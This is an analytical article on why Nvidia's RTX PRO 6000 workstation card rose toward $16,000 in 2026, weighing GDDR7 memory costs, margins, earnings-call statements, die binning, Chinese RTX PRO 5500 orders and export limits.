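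Nvidia's own margin matters much more. TechSpot assumed a 60% margin on GeForce cards when it modelled the effect of memory prices. At that margin, costs make up 40% of the price, so Nvidia would have to raise the price by $2.50 for each extra dollar of cost to keep the same margin. At July's module prices, higher memory costs would then account for 55% to 66% of the card's price increase. At a 75% margin, Nvidia would have to raise the price by $4 for each extra dollar of cost, and memory could account for 88% to 105% of the increase.

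The answer depends heavily on whether the markup counts as part of the cost of memory. A company that protects its percentage margin, which investors watch, can truthfully say that memory costs led it to raise prices. But the markup doesn't pay for any memory. Between $5,500 and $5,800 of the $7,435 is beyond what the extra modules cost at July's prices, and Nvidia can charge it only if buyers have no cheaper alternative. That makes this amount a scarcity premium, even if Nvidia set the price with its usual formula.

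Timing also counts against a simple cost explanation. TrendForce's forecasts imply that DRAM contract prices had roughly tripled by the second quarter of 2026, yet Nvidia still listed the card at $8,900 in May. A delay is normal because GPU companies buy memory on contracts that can cover months of production. TechSpot (2026) found the same delay with gaming cards, which in July cost on average only 16% more than at launch, although DDR5 had more than quadrupled in price. Shops were still selling stock they had bought months earlier.

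A delay fits the June increase better than the August one. The August increase of $2,750 is $86 per module, more than a 3GB module cost in July. Module prices would have had to more than double in two months to account for it, but TrendForce expected DRAM contract prices to rise by 13% to 18% in the quarter.

### Comparing cards with different amounts of memory

If memory costs caused the price increases, cards with similar memory should have gone up by similar amounts per gigabyte. Based on figures in TechSpot's August report on the $16,000 price, prices have risen since launch by at least $62 per gigabyte for the RTX 5090, $29 for the RTX 5070 and $6 for the RTX 5050. The RTX PRO 6000 rose by $77 per gigabyte.

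TechSpot (2026) published a fuller price survey later that month, covering the whole GeForce range, which makes the comparison more reliable. The next table uses its lowest US prices for cards in stock. The last column starts from November 2025, when the memory crisis had only just begun to affect graphics cards, instead of from launch. The November prices come from TechSpot's July survey, except for the RTX PRO 6000, where the starting price is Newegg's $7,999 sale.

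| Card | Memory | August 2026 price | Rise per GB since launch | Rise per GB since November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX PRO 6000 | 96GB GDDR7 | $16,000 | $77 | $83 |
| RTX 5090 | 32GB GDDR7 | $4,900 | $91 | $75 |
| RTX 5080 | 16GB GDDR7 | $1,550 | $34 | $36 |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 16GB GDDR7 | $1,050 | $19 | $20 |
| RTX 5070 | 12GB GDDR7 | $800 | $21 | $27 |
| RTX 5060 Ti 16GB | 16GB GDDR7 | $730 | $19 | $21 |
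| RTX 5060 Ti 8GB | 8GB GDDR7 | $500 | $15 | $20 |
| RTX 5060 | 8GB GDDR7 | $450 | $19 | $20 |
| RTX 5050 | 8GB GDDR6 | $300 | $6 | $6 |

The prices of five of the GDDR7 cards have risen by $15 to $21 per gigabyte since launch. Higher memory costs would explain an increase of about that size. The cards' 2GB modules went from $3 to $10 per gigabyte, and keeping a 60% margin means multiplying that $7 increase by 2.5, which adds $17.50 per gigabyte to the price.

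AMD's Radeon cards, which use GDDR6, rose by only $5 to $9 per gigabyte in the same survey. GDDR6 had gone up by $5.60, so AMD and its partners seem to have passed on their extra memory cost with little markup.

The two cards with the GB202 chip are far outside this pattern. The RTX 5090 uses the same cheaper 2GB modules as the rest of the GeForce range, yet its price rose by $91 per gigabyte. Even with a 75% margin, higher memory costs would account for only $28 of that. Most of the increase must have another cause, which probably also affects the RTX PRO 6000.

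Subtracting the extra cost of memory and a 60% margin leaves about $2,300 unexplained for the RTX 5090 and $2,600 to $3,400 for the RTX PRO 6000. These amounts are fairly close, although the RTX PRO 6000 has three times as much memory. This would be consistent with buyers paying extra for the GB202 chip, since each card has one. But the calculation is rough, and a higher margin would shrink or eliminate the unexplained part of the RTX PRO 6000's increase.

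Prices from July and August also suggest that memory costs alone don't explain the increase. TechSpot found that most GeForce cards rose by around 20% from July to August, whatever their memory capacity, and the RTX PRO 6000 rose 21% between June and August. If sellers were only covering the cost of memory, the percentages should have differed, because memory makes up a larger share of the price of some cards than others.

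There are several reasons to be careful with this comparison:

- **List and street prices.** The $16,000 is Nvidia's list price, while the GeForce prices are the cheapest in any shop. If a retailer had the RTX PRO 6000 for $14,500 in August, its rise per gigabyte since launch would be $62. The choice of starting price has a similar effect. Measured from the 2025 average of about $9,000, the rise to $16,000 is $73 per gigabyte.
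- **Module sizes.** The RTX PRO 6000 should have risen more per gigabyte than a GeForce card because its 3GB modules went up more. At July's prices and a 60% margin, the expected rise is $43 to $51. The right comparison for its $77 is therefore this figure, and not the $15 to $21 of the cheaper cards.
- **Memory types.** The RTX 5050 uses GDDR6, so its $6 says little about GDDR7. Its price didn't stay low for long either. By the autumn it cost $420 in the US, according to TechSpot, which is a rise of $21 per gigabyte.
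- **Scarcity of other cards.** The cheaper GeForce cards may include a scarcity premium as well. Earlier in 2026 TechSpot (2026) concluded that memory could not fully explain the price of the RTX 5070 Ti, because Nvidia had sharply cut production.

It is also unclear who buys the memory for GeForce cards. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia stopped supplying it to board partners in late 2025, but TechSpot reported rumors in July 2026 that Nvidia had raised the price of its GPU and memory bundles. If board partners buy their own memory, Nvidia's margin doesn't apply to it, and the close match with $17.50 is partly luck. This uncertainty doesn't affect the RTX PRO 6000 when Nvidia sells the finished card itself.

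Club386's *Average Nvidia GeForce RTX 50 GPU prices rise by up to 39%* (2026) compares median prices at Newegg in June and August, and finds "not a clean correlation" between the price changes and memory. The RTX 5060 Ti 16GB rose 39% and the RTX 5070 Ti did not rise at all, though both have 16GB. Over two months, the results depend heavily on when each card's price went up. The increases from launch prices to the August medians follow much the same pattern as TechSpot's prices, at $19 to $31 per gigabyte for the cheaper GDDR7 cards and $84 for the RTX 5090.

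### The claim that costs explain only 8%

One widely available figure for pass-through, 8%, is much lower than these estimates. It comes from the unsourced reader comment under the June Tom's Hardware article, which Gizchina reported as Tom's Hardware's own analysis.

Gizchina also gives the 8% figure two meanings. In its list of key points, it writes that 8% of the price increase comes from manufacturing costs, but further down it writes that manufacturing costs have increased by 8%.

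The module prices make both versions unlikely. If higher memory prices added $1,632 to the cost of making the card, and this was only an 8% increase, the card would have cost over $20,000 to make in 2025, when shops sold it for less than half of that. Even in the cheapest case above, where memory added $672, the card would have cost $8,400 to make, which would have left almost nothing for Nvidia or the shop.

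The version in which costs explain 8% of the price increase is at least possible. The card's price had risen by $4,685 at that point, and 8% of that is $375, or about $12 per module. A 3GB module would then have cost $21, about the same as a 2GB module in July. Nvidia might have been using memory bought at that price under an old contract, but nobody has reported this. If modules cost $60 to $70, memory would account for 35% to 42% of the June increase.

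The reader was probably right that most of the increase was not due to costs, but there is no known basis for the 8%.

### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-Jung, predicted in July 2026 that 2027 would be the memory industry's worst year ever and that demand would exceed supply even beyond 2030. The company should know its order book well, but it also benefits when customers expect shortages, because they are then more willing to sign long contracts at high prices.

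Some independent forecasts have become more optimistic since then. In September, *Sigmaintell* (Chiang, 2026) reported that the Beijing consultancy of that name expected the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027 as manufacturers added capacity. But in late October, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cited industry sources who expected supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two to three quarters. They thought the shortage would get worse in 2027, even though prices were rising more slowly.

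In Seoul on 18 November, TrendForce forecast that general-purpose DRAM prices would rise 5% to 10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3% to 8% in the second, and 0% to 5% in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Compounded, these increases come to 8% to 31% over the year.

A week later TrendForce lowered its forecast for the value of DRAM production in 2027 to $1.153 trillion, still 69% more than in 2026. Some cloud companies had begun to order less server memory, according to IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026) ("TrendForce cuts its 2027 memory forecast, DRAM contract prices may be flat in the second half"). TrendForce expected other cloud companies to buy that memory quickly, keeping supply tight, but said contract prices could stop rising in the second half of the year.

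In the latest forecast, from 27 November, TrendForce now expects contract prices for all types of DRAM to start falling in the first quarter of 2028, according to すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026) ("Will high memory prices end after late 2027?"). Morales (2026) notes in *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* that this is years earlier than the manufacturers predict.

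None of these forecasts is specifically about 3GB GDDR7 modules, whose price has already departed from the general trend once. If it followed TrendForce's forecast for 2027, the memory on an RTX PRO 6000 would cost Nvidia another $160 to $690 by the end of the year. If the price then fell to half its July 2026 level, Nvidia would save only about $1,000 per card. Cheaper memory is therefore unlikely to bring the card back to its 2025 price unless Nvidia also gives up much of the markup.

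## Nvidia's accounts and public statements

Nvidia does not seem to have publicly explained either price increase. Tom's Hardware wrote that the company "quietly" raised the price to $13,250, and the article includes no comment from Nvidia. Nvidia's executives held an earnings call with financial analysts on 26 August 2026, about two weeks after TechSpot reported the $16,000 price. The transcript, FactSet's *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), does not mention the RTX PRO 6000.

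The executives discussed memory costs and price increases only in general terms. Nvidia's overall profit margin, which it publishes every quarter, stayed close to 75% through October 2026, even though memory prices had risen severalfold. But the card is such a small part of Nvidia's business that the card's own margin could have changed a lot without anyone outside the company noticing.

### What a margin shows about pricing

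Gross margin is the share of the price that remains after the cost of making the product:

gross margin = (price − cost) ÷ price

Suppose a card costs $3,000 to make and sells for $8,000, and then the cost rises to $5,000. The manufacturer could raise the price by $2,000 to cover the increase, or raise it further to keep the same percentage margin.

| Hypothetical card | Cost | Price | Gross profit | Gross margin |
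|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $3,000 | $8,000 | $5,000 | 62.5% |
| Extra cost passed on dollar for dollar | $5,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | 50% |
| Same margin kept | $5,000 | $13,333 | $8,333 | 62.5% |

At $10,000 the manufacturer earns as much per card as before, but its margin falls to 50%. To keep the margin at 62.5%, it has to raise the original price by $5,333, of which only $2,000 pays for the higher cost. So if costs have risen and the margin has not fallen, the price must have risen by more than the cost did.

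A manufacturer can earn more per card even when its margin falls. At $12,000, the margin on this card would be 58%, lower than before, but the manufacturer would make $7,000 per card instead of $5,000.

### Nvidia's gross margin since 2025

The table uses margins under standard US accounting rules (GAAP) because Nvidia redefined its non-GAAP figures in early 2026. The figures come from Nvidia (2025), Nvidia (2026) and Nvidia's November 2026 release. The forecast comes from *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of the company's November filing. The table leaves out the quarter that ended in January 2026.

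| Quarter ended | Revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $44.1 billion | 60.5% |
| July 2025 | $46.7 billion | 72.4% |
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion | 73.4% |
| April 2026 | $81.6 billion | 74.9% |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion | 75.0% |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | 74.8% |
| January 2027 (forecast) | $130 billion | 71–72% |

A $4.5 billion charge for the H20, a data-center chip for the Chinese market, lowered the April 2025 figure, which would otherwise have been about 71%. The margin had been 75.1% in the quarter to July 2024, so the 2026 figures are a return to an earlier level rather than a record.

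In the quarter to July 2026, which included the June increase in the card's price, Nvidia's revenue was 106% higher than a year earlier and its cost of sales was 87% higher. The quarter to October was the first to include at least two full months at $16,000, and Nvidia's margin was almost the same as in the July quarter.

By the reasoning above, this would suggest that Nvidia raised prices by more than its costs rose, but only if it was selling the same products as before and paying more to make them, and neither is certain. Nvidia's product range changes quickly, and a shift towards more profitable products raises the overall margin even if no price changes. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, attributed the steady margin in the July quarter to a similar mix of products.

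Nvidia may also have been selling products with memory it bought before the worst of the price increases. At the end of July it held $31.6 billion of inventory, about four months' worth at the rate it was then selling. Some of that was for the launch of Vera Rubin, its new data-center platform.

### What executives said about memory and prices

In November 2025, well before Nvidia raised the card's price, Kress said that input costs were rising but that the company was "working to hold gross margins in the mid-seventies", according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). To keep a 75% gross margin, Nvidia would have to raise prices by four dollars for each extra dollar of cost.

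By August 2026 Nvidia had temporarily given up on the target. Kress told analysts that the company faced "extreme pricing conditions in memory", that prices had risen more than it expected, and that they would rise further into 2027. She forecast a margin of 74% for the October quarter and a low of 71% to 72% for the January quarter. The October margin was 74.8%, but in November Nvidia still expected 71% to 72% for the January quarter.

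Kress's statement is the best evidence that higher memory prices affected Nvidia. The module prices in the previous section come from unnamed sources, whereas Kress was speaking on the record to investors, who can sue over misleading statements. But she was talking about memory for the whole company and did not single out GDDR7.

Nvidia's forecast for the January quarter implies that its costs will rise about 27% from the October quarter, while its revenue rises 12%. Kress said the margin would then settle at 72% to 73% in fiscal 2028 as "executed price increases take effect in Q1". Fiscal 2028 starts around the beginning of February 2027. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) also reported in November that rising costs had led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for fiscal 2028.

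The price increases Kress described can't include the RTX PRO 6000's rise to $16,000, because they start about six months later. She didn't name any products, but she was probably talking about data-center systems, which customers order long in advance. Nvidia can change prices in its online store at any time, which may be why the workstation card's price rose in June, when the company's margin was still 75% and most of its other customers had yet to pay more.

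Even a margin of 72% to 73% could include a large markup. If Nvidia's costs rose by 14% and it raised prices by the same dollar amount, its margin would fall from 75% to 72.5%. If costs rise by more than 14% and the margin is still 72.5%, prices will have risen by more than costs in dollars.

Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, asked on the August call how much of Nvidia's expected growth came from different products, and said he assumed some of it came from higher prices. Jensen Huang, then the chief executive, talked at length about demand and supply but didn't address pricing. Huang resigned in November, and Kress became interim chief executive while remaining finance chief.

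Huang and Kress were much more open about shortages. In August they said that demand would grow by about 100% in fiscal 2028 but that Nvidia had the supply to grow by only about 70%. Kress expected supply to be a bottleneck until at least the end of that year. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that Nvidia had raised its growth forecast to roughly 75% by November. A company that cannot meet demand has little reason to keep prices down. Here too, the executives were talking mainly about data centers, so their remarks are only indirect evidence that scarcity raised the price of a workstation card.

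### Supply commitments

Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, secwatch.observer reported in November. (Shilov's total of $540 billion also includes commitments to customers.) At the October quarter's rate of spending, $390 billion would cover the cost of everything Nvidia sells for more than three years.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* put the August figure for memory at $160 billion. If the $279 billion total included that memory, it made up 57% of the commitments. Kress said in August that the biggest part of the supply commitments fell in the first three years, and in November that the agreements ran to the end of the decade.

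How the commitments affect the card's cost depends on their terms, which Nvidia doesn't publish. If they fix the price of memory, Nvidia may be paying well below the $60 to $70 reported for a 3GB module, and less of the card's price increase would come from passing on higher memory costs. But Kress said memory prices had risen more than the company expected, so the commitments evidently don't protect it completely. It is also unclear how much of the memory is GDDR7. Most of it is probably HBM and other memory for data centers, where Nvidia makes nearly all of its money.

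### Revenue from workstation cards

Nvidia used to report workstation revenue separately, under the name Professional Visualization. It reported $760 million for the quarter to October 2025, 56% more than a year earlier. That figure included graphics cards and the DGX Spark, a small desktop AI computer that went on sale that quarter.

By August 2026 Nvidia had replaced its Professional Visualization segment with a much broader one, Edge Computing, which also covers gaming cards, cars and robots. Edge Computing revenue was $7.2 billion in the quarter to July 2026, up 27% from a year earlier, and $8.2 billion in the quarter to October, up 42%. The growth rate implies that the same products brought in about $5.8 billion in the quarter to October 2025, of which Professional Visualization would have been about 13%. Nvidia stopped publishing the more useful Professional Visualization figure sometime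 in the months before the card's price rose sharply.

Jon Peddie Research, which tracks the graphics industry, attributed the growth in the July quarter to strong sales of Blackwell workstation products and said that high memory and system prices had held back demand for consumer PCs. Its account of workstation sales seems to conflict with TrendForce's remark in early July that the RTX PRO 6000 had not led to the expected surge in GDDR7 orders.

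Both can be true, because revenue depends on price as well as units sold. At $13,250, Nvidia could sell a third fewer cards than at $8,900 and bring in the same revenue. The growth may also have come from other workstation products. Nvidia doesn't publish unit sales for the card, so outsiders can't tell how much of the growth came from higher prices.

### Why the overall margin says little about this card

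Blackwood (2026) reports in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that data-center products made up about 93% of Nvidia's revenue in the October quarter. The overall gross margin of 74.8% is therefore mostly a data-center margin. It is compatible with a data-center margin anywhere from 72.9%, if Edge Computing had no costs, to 80.5%, if Edge Computing made no gross profit.

The effect of a single card is smaller still. If the RTX PRO 6000 brings in $1 billion a quarter, which is probably an overestimate given the old Professional Visualization figure, raising its margin by 20 percentage points would raise Nvidia's overall margin by less than 0.2 points. Nvidia's margin forecast for the October quarter had a range of 0.5 points in either direction.

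Nvidia doesn't publish the card's cost or margin, so the next table shows what different starting margins would imply. It assumes that Nvidia received the full $8,565 in 2025 and $16,000 in August 2026, and that the only change in cost was the extra $1,632 to $1,952 for memory at July's module prices.

| Assumed margin in 2025 | Implied cost in 2025 | Cost in August 2026 | Margin at $16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
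| 50% | $4,283 | $5,915–6,235 | 61–63% |
| 60% | $3,426 | $5,058–5,378 | 66–68% |
| 75% | $2,141 | $3,773–4,093 | 74–76% |

If Nvidia already had a 75% margin on the card in 2025, a price of $16,000 would keep that margin almost unchanged. That would be consistent with Nvidia trying to hold its margins in the mid-seventies. If the card was initially less profitable than Nvidia's average product, the price increase raised its margin, by as much as 13 points in the table.

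## Reports on chip supply, Chinese orders and export rules

Reuters reported in October 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered more than six million RTX PRO 5500 cards, at least twice as many as Nvidia could make in 2027. The RTX PRO 5500 uses the same GB202 chip as the RTX PRO 6000, so the orders could make the RTX PRO 6000 scarcer too. But the orders are unlikely to be the reason for the $16,000 price, because Nvidia had raised the price by 13 August, a month before the RTX PRO 5500 appeared. Cards with the GB202 chip seem to have been scarce before August, though the evidence is weaker.

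### How one chip design becomes several cards

Nvidia relies on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes chips on silicon wafers and cuts each wafer into pieces called dies. GB202 dies are large, so many have a defect. Nvidia can switch off the faulty blocks of cores and sell the die in a card that needs fewer working cores. The industry calls sorting dies this way "binning".

The figures below come from TechRadar and Tom's Hardware's *Gaming takes a backseat as Nvidia overhauls the RTX 5090*. The core counts in the last two rows assume 128 cores per block, as in the other cards.

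| Card | Working blocks, out of 192 | Cores | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX PRO 6000 | 188 (98%) | 24,064 | 96GB |
| RTX PRO 5500 | 170 (89%) | 21,760 | 84GB |
| GeForce RTX 5090 | 170 (89%) | 21,760 | 32GB |
| RTX 6000D, for China only | 156 (81%) | 19,968 | 84GB |
| RTX PRO 5000 | 110 (57%) | 14,080 | Up to 72GB |

A die can be used in any card in this table that requires no more working blocks than the die has. A die with 175 working blocks has enough for an RTX PRO 5500 but not for an RTX PRO 6000. One with 190 could go into any of the five cards.

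### Do the cards compete for the same chips?

TechRadar argued in November that the RTX 5090 had become so hard to find because Nvidia could make more profit by putting the dies in more expensive cards. The RTX 5090 launched at $1,999, while Chinese companies had agreed to pay about $11,400 for an RTX PRO 5500 with the same grade of die.

TechRadar thought the extra memory fell far short of explaining the price gap, and July's module prices support this. The 28 modules of 3GB on an RTX PRO 5500 would cost $1,680 to $1,960, leaving at least $9,400 of the Chinese price for everything else. The sixteen smaller modules on an RTX 5090 would cost about $320, leaving less than $1,700 of its launch price. The actual difference is smaller, since the cheapest RTX 5090 in US shops already cost $4,900 in August. But board partners and shops take a share of that, so Nvidia still has good reason to prefer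 the RTX PRO 5500.

The argument is much weaker for the RTX PRO 6000, because the two cards use different grades of die. Most dies that end up in an RTX PRO 5500 were presumably not good enough for an RTX PRO 6000. A die that is good enough brings in more money in an RTX PRO 6000. At $16,000, that card leaves about $14,000 after the cost of its memory, roughly $4,300 more than an RTX PRO 5500 leaves at the Chinese price. Nvidia would have no reason to switch off working blocks in its best dies unless it had more of those dies than it could sell in $16,000 cards.

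Chinese orders could even increase the supply of RTX PRO 6000s, since every extra wafer also produces some top-grade dies. Nvidia doesn't publish its yields, but suppose, using invented figures, that 30% of GB202 dies have at least 188 working blocks and 50% have between 170 and 187. To make 3 million RTX PRO 5500s from the second group alone, Nvidia would need 6 million dies, and 1.8 million of those would be good enough for an RTX PRO 6000.

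The opportunity cost also gives a rough minimum price for the RTX PRO 6000. If Nvidia can sell as many RTX PRO 5500s as it likes for $11,400, it shouldn't sell an RTX PRO 6000 for less than about $11,700, which is that price plus the cost of four more memory modules. This would make a return to the 2025 price unlikely while the orders last, but it doesn't explain a price of $16,000.

The two cards compete more directly for memory, since both use 3GB modules. Three million RTX PRO 5500s would need 84 million modules, enough for 2.6 million RTX PRO 6000s. Both cards also depend on how much of its TSMC capacity Nvidia gives to GB202. Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* that two of Reuters' sources expected Nvidia to use much of that capacity for the Rubin data-center platform from 2027. TSMC declined to comment. If Nvidia orders fewer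 GB202 wafers, every card in the table becomes scarcer.

### The RTX PRO 5500 and the export limit

*NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7* (Lilly, 2026) reports that Nvidia added the RTX PRO 5500 to its website in September 2026, apparently without a press release. The card has 84GB of GDDR7, 1,398 GB/s of bandwidth and a 600W power rating. It has 12.5% less memory and 22% less bandwidth than the RTX PRO 6000. Users can divide it into two isolated 42GB parts. TechRadar describes it as a card for rack-mounted workstations.

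PNY lists the card's memory bus as 416 bits wide. Lilly pointed out that this would require a mix of 3GB and 4GB modules, unless PNY had made a typo and the real width was 448 bits. A typo seems more likely, because TechRadar counts 28 modules of 3GB on the two sides of the board. At two modules per controller, that means 14 controllers, which make 448 bits.

By the same arithmetic, the bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s is what 14 of GB202's 16 controllers provide at the memory speed of the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition:

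1,597 GB/s × 14 ÷ 16 ≈ 1,397 GB/s

With all 16 controllers, the card would have had almost 1,600 GB/s of bandwidth. Nvidia may have switched off two controllers to stay below an export limit of 1,400 GB/s. The change also lets Nvidia use dies with one or two faulty controllers, so the specifications alone don't prove that such a limit exists.

The main official document on exports of AI chips to China in 2026 doesn't contain a limit of 1,400 GB/s. It is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports. Since 15 January 2026, the bureau has considered license applications for China case by case if a chip is below both of these limits:

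- a total memory bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s
- a "total processing performance" of 21,000, a score based on the chip's speed and the length of the numbers it calculates with

The RTX PRO 5500 has less than a quarter of the permitted bandwidth. But the rule applies to chips that need a license, such as Nvidia's H200, an older data-center chip. It doesn't set the level below which a chip needs no license.

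Nvidia could not fill the Chinese orders under this rule. It covers only chips already on sale in the United States in January 2026, eight months before the RTX PRO 5500 appeared. It also limits shipments to China to half the number that American customers receive. To send six million cards to China, Nvidia would have to sell twelve million in the United States, four times its reported maximum annual output.

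Nvidia and its customers must therefore believe that the card doesn't need this kind of license, and Reuters calls it "export-compliant". The US government can also restrict a chip by writing directly to its manufacturer, as it did with Nvidia's H20 in April 2025. A similar letter could have set a limit of 1,400 GB/s, but no official document has confirmed that figure, which is a plausible inference from the card's design.

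If the limit is real, it also rules out all three editions of the RTX PRO 6000. Chinese companies could not then buy the card legally, and their orders could affect its price only through the chips, memory and factory capacity it shares with the RTX PRO 5500.

### The Chinese orders

The first sign of large orders came on 27 September, two weeks after the card appeared. China's industry ministry had asked companies including ByteDance and Alibaba how many RTX PRO 5500s they planned to buy, according to AsiaOne's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to buy new Nvidia chips* (2026). Liu first reported this for the technology news site The Information in *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba*, citing two people familiar with the matter. Liu also wrote that Chinese AI companies were struggling to find enough computing power for their chatbots and agents.

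Reuters published the order figures on 20 October. The text appears in BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). All of the figures come from three unnamed people, but not every figure has the same support:

| Reuters' figure | Number of sources |
|---|---|
| Over 3 million cards ordered by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent | Two |
| A price of about $11,400 per card | Two |
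| Over 6 million cards ordered by all Chinese customers | Two |
| At most 3 million cards made worldwide in 2027 | One |
| Partners may receive only 5% to 10% of what they ordered | One |

The production and delivery figures are the least certain, and they are hard to reconcile. If Nvidia made three million cards and sent them all to China, it could fill half of the orders, but deliveries of 5% to 10% would mean only 300,000 to 600,000 cards. Nvidia may expect to make far fewer than three million, or it may plan to sell most of them elsewhere. The 5% to 10% figure may also cover only the first deliveries.

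A production run of three million would be very large for a workstation card. At $11,400 each, the cards would bring in $34 billion a year, or about $8.6 billion a quarter, which is more than the $8.2 billion that Nvidia's whole Edge Computing segment, including all its gaming cards, brought in during the quarter to October 2026.

The best evidence that the orders exist is a much smaller order from Tansun Technology, a company listed in Shenzhen. On 13 October, Tansun told investors that it was buying 20,000 RTX PRO 5500s and warned that shortages and foreign technology restrictions could delay or reduce the delivery, according to Kwon (2026), in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* ("Chinese big tech demands 46 trillion won of chips"). This is stronger evidence than an unnamed source because a listed company can get into trouble for a false disclosure. But 20,000 cards are only 0.3% of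 the reported total.

The total probably overstates how many cards Chinese companies would buy. Customers who expect to receive a tenth of their order have a reason to ask for ten times what they need, and they may place the same order with several suppliers. An order also doesn't mean the customer has paid, and Nvidia has said it can't guarantee delivery.

Still, demand has changed since 2025, when Nvidia offered Chinese customers the RTX 6000D, a similar card with fewer working blocks. Kwon writes that the customers considered it too expensive for its performance. Stan writes that they were also hoping Washington would allow more powerful chips, and that this hope had since faded. US rules still bar sales to China of the B300, one of Nvidia's Blackwell data-center chips. The companies mainly want the RTX PRO 5500 for inference, which generally needs less computing power than training.

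### Where the 1% figure comes from

In November many reports claimed that Nvidia would deliver only 1% of the Chinese orders. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* shows that the figure comes from a Bloomberg report of 4 November. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected Nvidia to deliver "some tens of thousands, or roughly 1%" of the cards within the next few months.

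The Tom's Hardware headline leaves out the time limit on the 1% figure, which changes its meaning. Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026) gives more of Bloomberg's details. Chinese companies expected thousands of cards by December and tens of thousands in February 2027, so the 1% covers four months. One large buyer's internal forecast put total deliveries at up to 700,000 by the end of 2027, about 12% of the six million ordered. Radar Digital is a minor site, but its account fits the part Tom's Hardware quotes, and the 12% is close to Reuters' range of 5% to 10%.

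The value of the orders probably hadn't risen much, although Tom's Hardware also wrote that it had gone from $35 billion to $70 billion. The $35 billion was for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent alone, while the $70 billion is for all Chinese customers. Reuters had already reported over six million orders in October, which at $11,400 per card comes to at least $68 billion.

Reuters and Bloomberg agree on the approximate number of orders, the price and the shortage. Both relied on unnamed sources, who may have been the same people. If they were different people, their agreement makes the story considerably more reliable. Nvidia did not confirm the delivery figures to Bloomberg. Its spokesperson criticized both the US export restrictions and China's limits on imports.

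### The RTX 5090 shortage

The RTX 5090 would be the first card to suffer if Nvidia started saving dies for the RTX PRO 5500, because both need 170 working blocks. In October 2026 it became very hard to buy. TechRadar's November article covers the main claims about the cause, which vary a lot in quality:

| Date in 2026 | Claim | Origin | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 October | All future GB202 chips will go to RTX PRO cards | MEGAsizeGPU, a leaker | Weak: no document or named source |
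| October | Nvidia will stop making every version of the RTX 5090 | hongxing2020, who posted what was supposedly a factory notice | Weak: nobody has authenticated the notice |
| 16 October | The RTX 5090 has "definitely not been discontinued", but supply is limited | Jeff Fisher, a senior vice president at Nvidia | Good, but Fisher didn't say how Nvidia divides up its chips |
| 26 October | A board partner can no longer order the parts for an RTX 5090 | der8auer, a German hardware expert known for overclocking | Moderate: one unnamed company |

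Fisher's denial contradicts the supposed factory notice but not the claim that more chips are going to workstation cards. Nvidia could keep the RTX 5090 in its range while making very few. Four days before Fisher spoke, Darren Allan, another TechRadar writer, predicted that Nvidia would let stock dwindle without ever announcing an end to the card.

The board partner's account is the most informative. Nvidia supplies the GB202 chip and 32GB of memory for an RTX 5090 as a kit. The partner told der8auer that it could neither order kits nor join a waiting list, as it had in earlier shortages. Nvidia had never told it that the card was discontinued. This is consistent with Nvidia sending the chips elsewhere, but a shortage of memory for the kits would also explain it. One company's experience may also not be typical.

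TechRadar ran headlines about RTX 5090s selling for as much as $9,000, which is 84% more than TechSpot's lowest price for a card in stock in August. In one of them, TechRadar blamed companies that build AI servers for buying the cards by the pallet, but added that the photos behind the story might be AI-generated. The price is still believable, because Tom's Hardware found third-party sellers asking almost $10,000 in mid-October. Neither figure shows what Nvidia earns, because resellers keep the markup.

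The RTX 5090 seems to have been much cheaper in France at some point. A price tracker beside Le Comptoir du Hardware's 14 September article, *RTX PRO 5500 Blackwell* (2026), shows 42 RTX 5090 offers in stock at €2,423 to €4,302, presumably including tax. The tracker is undated. If its prices are from September, the worst of the shortage either started later or hadn't yet reached France.

### Prices per gigabyte

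Per gigabyte of memory, one of the two known prices of the RTX PRO 5500 is higher than Nvidia's list price for the RTX PRO 6000, and the other is lower.

| Card and price | Price per GB of memory |
|---|---|
| RTX PRO 6000, Connection's listing in March 2025, $8,565 | $89 |
| RTX PRO 5500, Chinese orders, $11,400 | $136 |
| RTX 5090, lowest US price in August 2026, $4,900 | $153 |
| RTX PRO 6000, Nvidia's list price in August 2026, $16,000 | $167 |
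| RTX PRO 5500, SHI, $17,999 | $214 |
| RTX 5090, reported price in autumn 2026, $9,000 | $281 |

Chinese companies would pay 19% less per gigabyte for the RTX PRO 5500 than Nvidia's list price for the RTX PRO 6000. Such a discount is not surprising for orders this large, and the RTX PRO 5500 is also slower. At the RTX PRO 5500's price per gigabyte, an RTX PRO 6000 would cost about $13,000, close to its list price in June.

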